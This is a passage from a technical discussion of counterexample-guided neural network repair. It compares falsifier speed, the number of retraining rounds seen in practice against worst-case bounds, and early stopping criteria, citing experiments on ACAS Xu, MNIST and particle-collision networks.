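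Finding counterexamples faster did not always make the whole repair faster. On ACAS Xu, where the gradient attack generally found nothing, Boetius and colleagues used a falsifier called SpecAttack. It was about ten times faster than the verifier, but its advantage over using the early-exit verifier alone was smaller than they expected. SpecAttack sometimes increased the number of rounds and sometimes led to networks whose final verification took longer. Its running time also grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and on MNIST, which has 784 inputs, it was slower than using the early-exit verifier alone.

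### Rounds in practice

The worst-case bounds are poor predictions of how many rounds a run takes. In experiments by Boetius and colleagues, the accumulate-and-retrain loop showed no sign of running forever. In the portfolio experiments, it needed two rounds on average, while the online trainer with a worst-case oracle needed about 1,000 for a tolerance of 0.002. If GD were 1 in those problems, the bound would be 250,000 rounds.

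Part of the gap arises because D measures the whole set K, while the regret against a particular repair depends on that repair's distance from the starting weights. With G = 1, ε = 0.1 and a step size suited to the distance, a repair at a distance of 0.5 takes 25 rounds and one at a distance of 5 takes 2,500. The trainer does not know the distance in advance, but can try small sets K first.

The examples behind the lower bounds also need many unrelated constraints that the oracle has to reveal separately. But if one fault in a network causes violations at many nearby inputs, a single counterexample can be enough to correct them all. The bounds are also a poor guide to how Besancon and Kurtz's method performs. For a decision set centred at zero, its bound is 16 times that of the gradient algorithm of Ben-Tal and colleagues. Yet on large problems, especially those with large uncertainty sets,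 it was faster than the existing methods they tested.

It therefore makes sense to treat T as a limit and stop earlier if measurements from the run certify the result. With a worst-case oracle, a trainer can stop once V, the average recorded violation over all rounds so far, is at most ε. In weighted training with a finite list, one can measure the mixture's largest average loss after each round. Chen and colleagues used 50 rounds with four losses. With those numbers, their theorem still allows an error of 0.24 on losses between 0 and 1.

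The bounds can also be too optimistic, because they assume the oracles always succeed. About 10% of the repairs of the particle-collision networks failed whichever verifier was used, because training could not remove the counterexamples already found.
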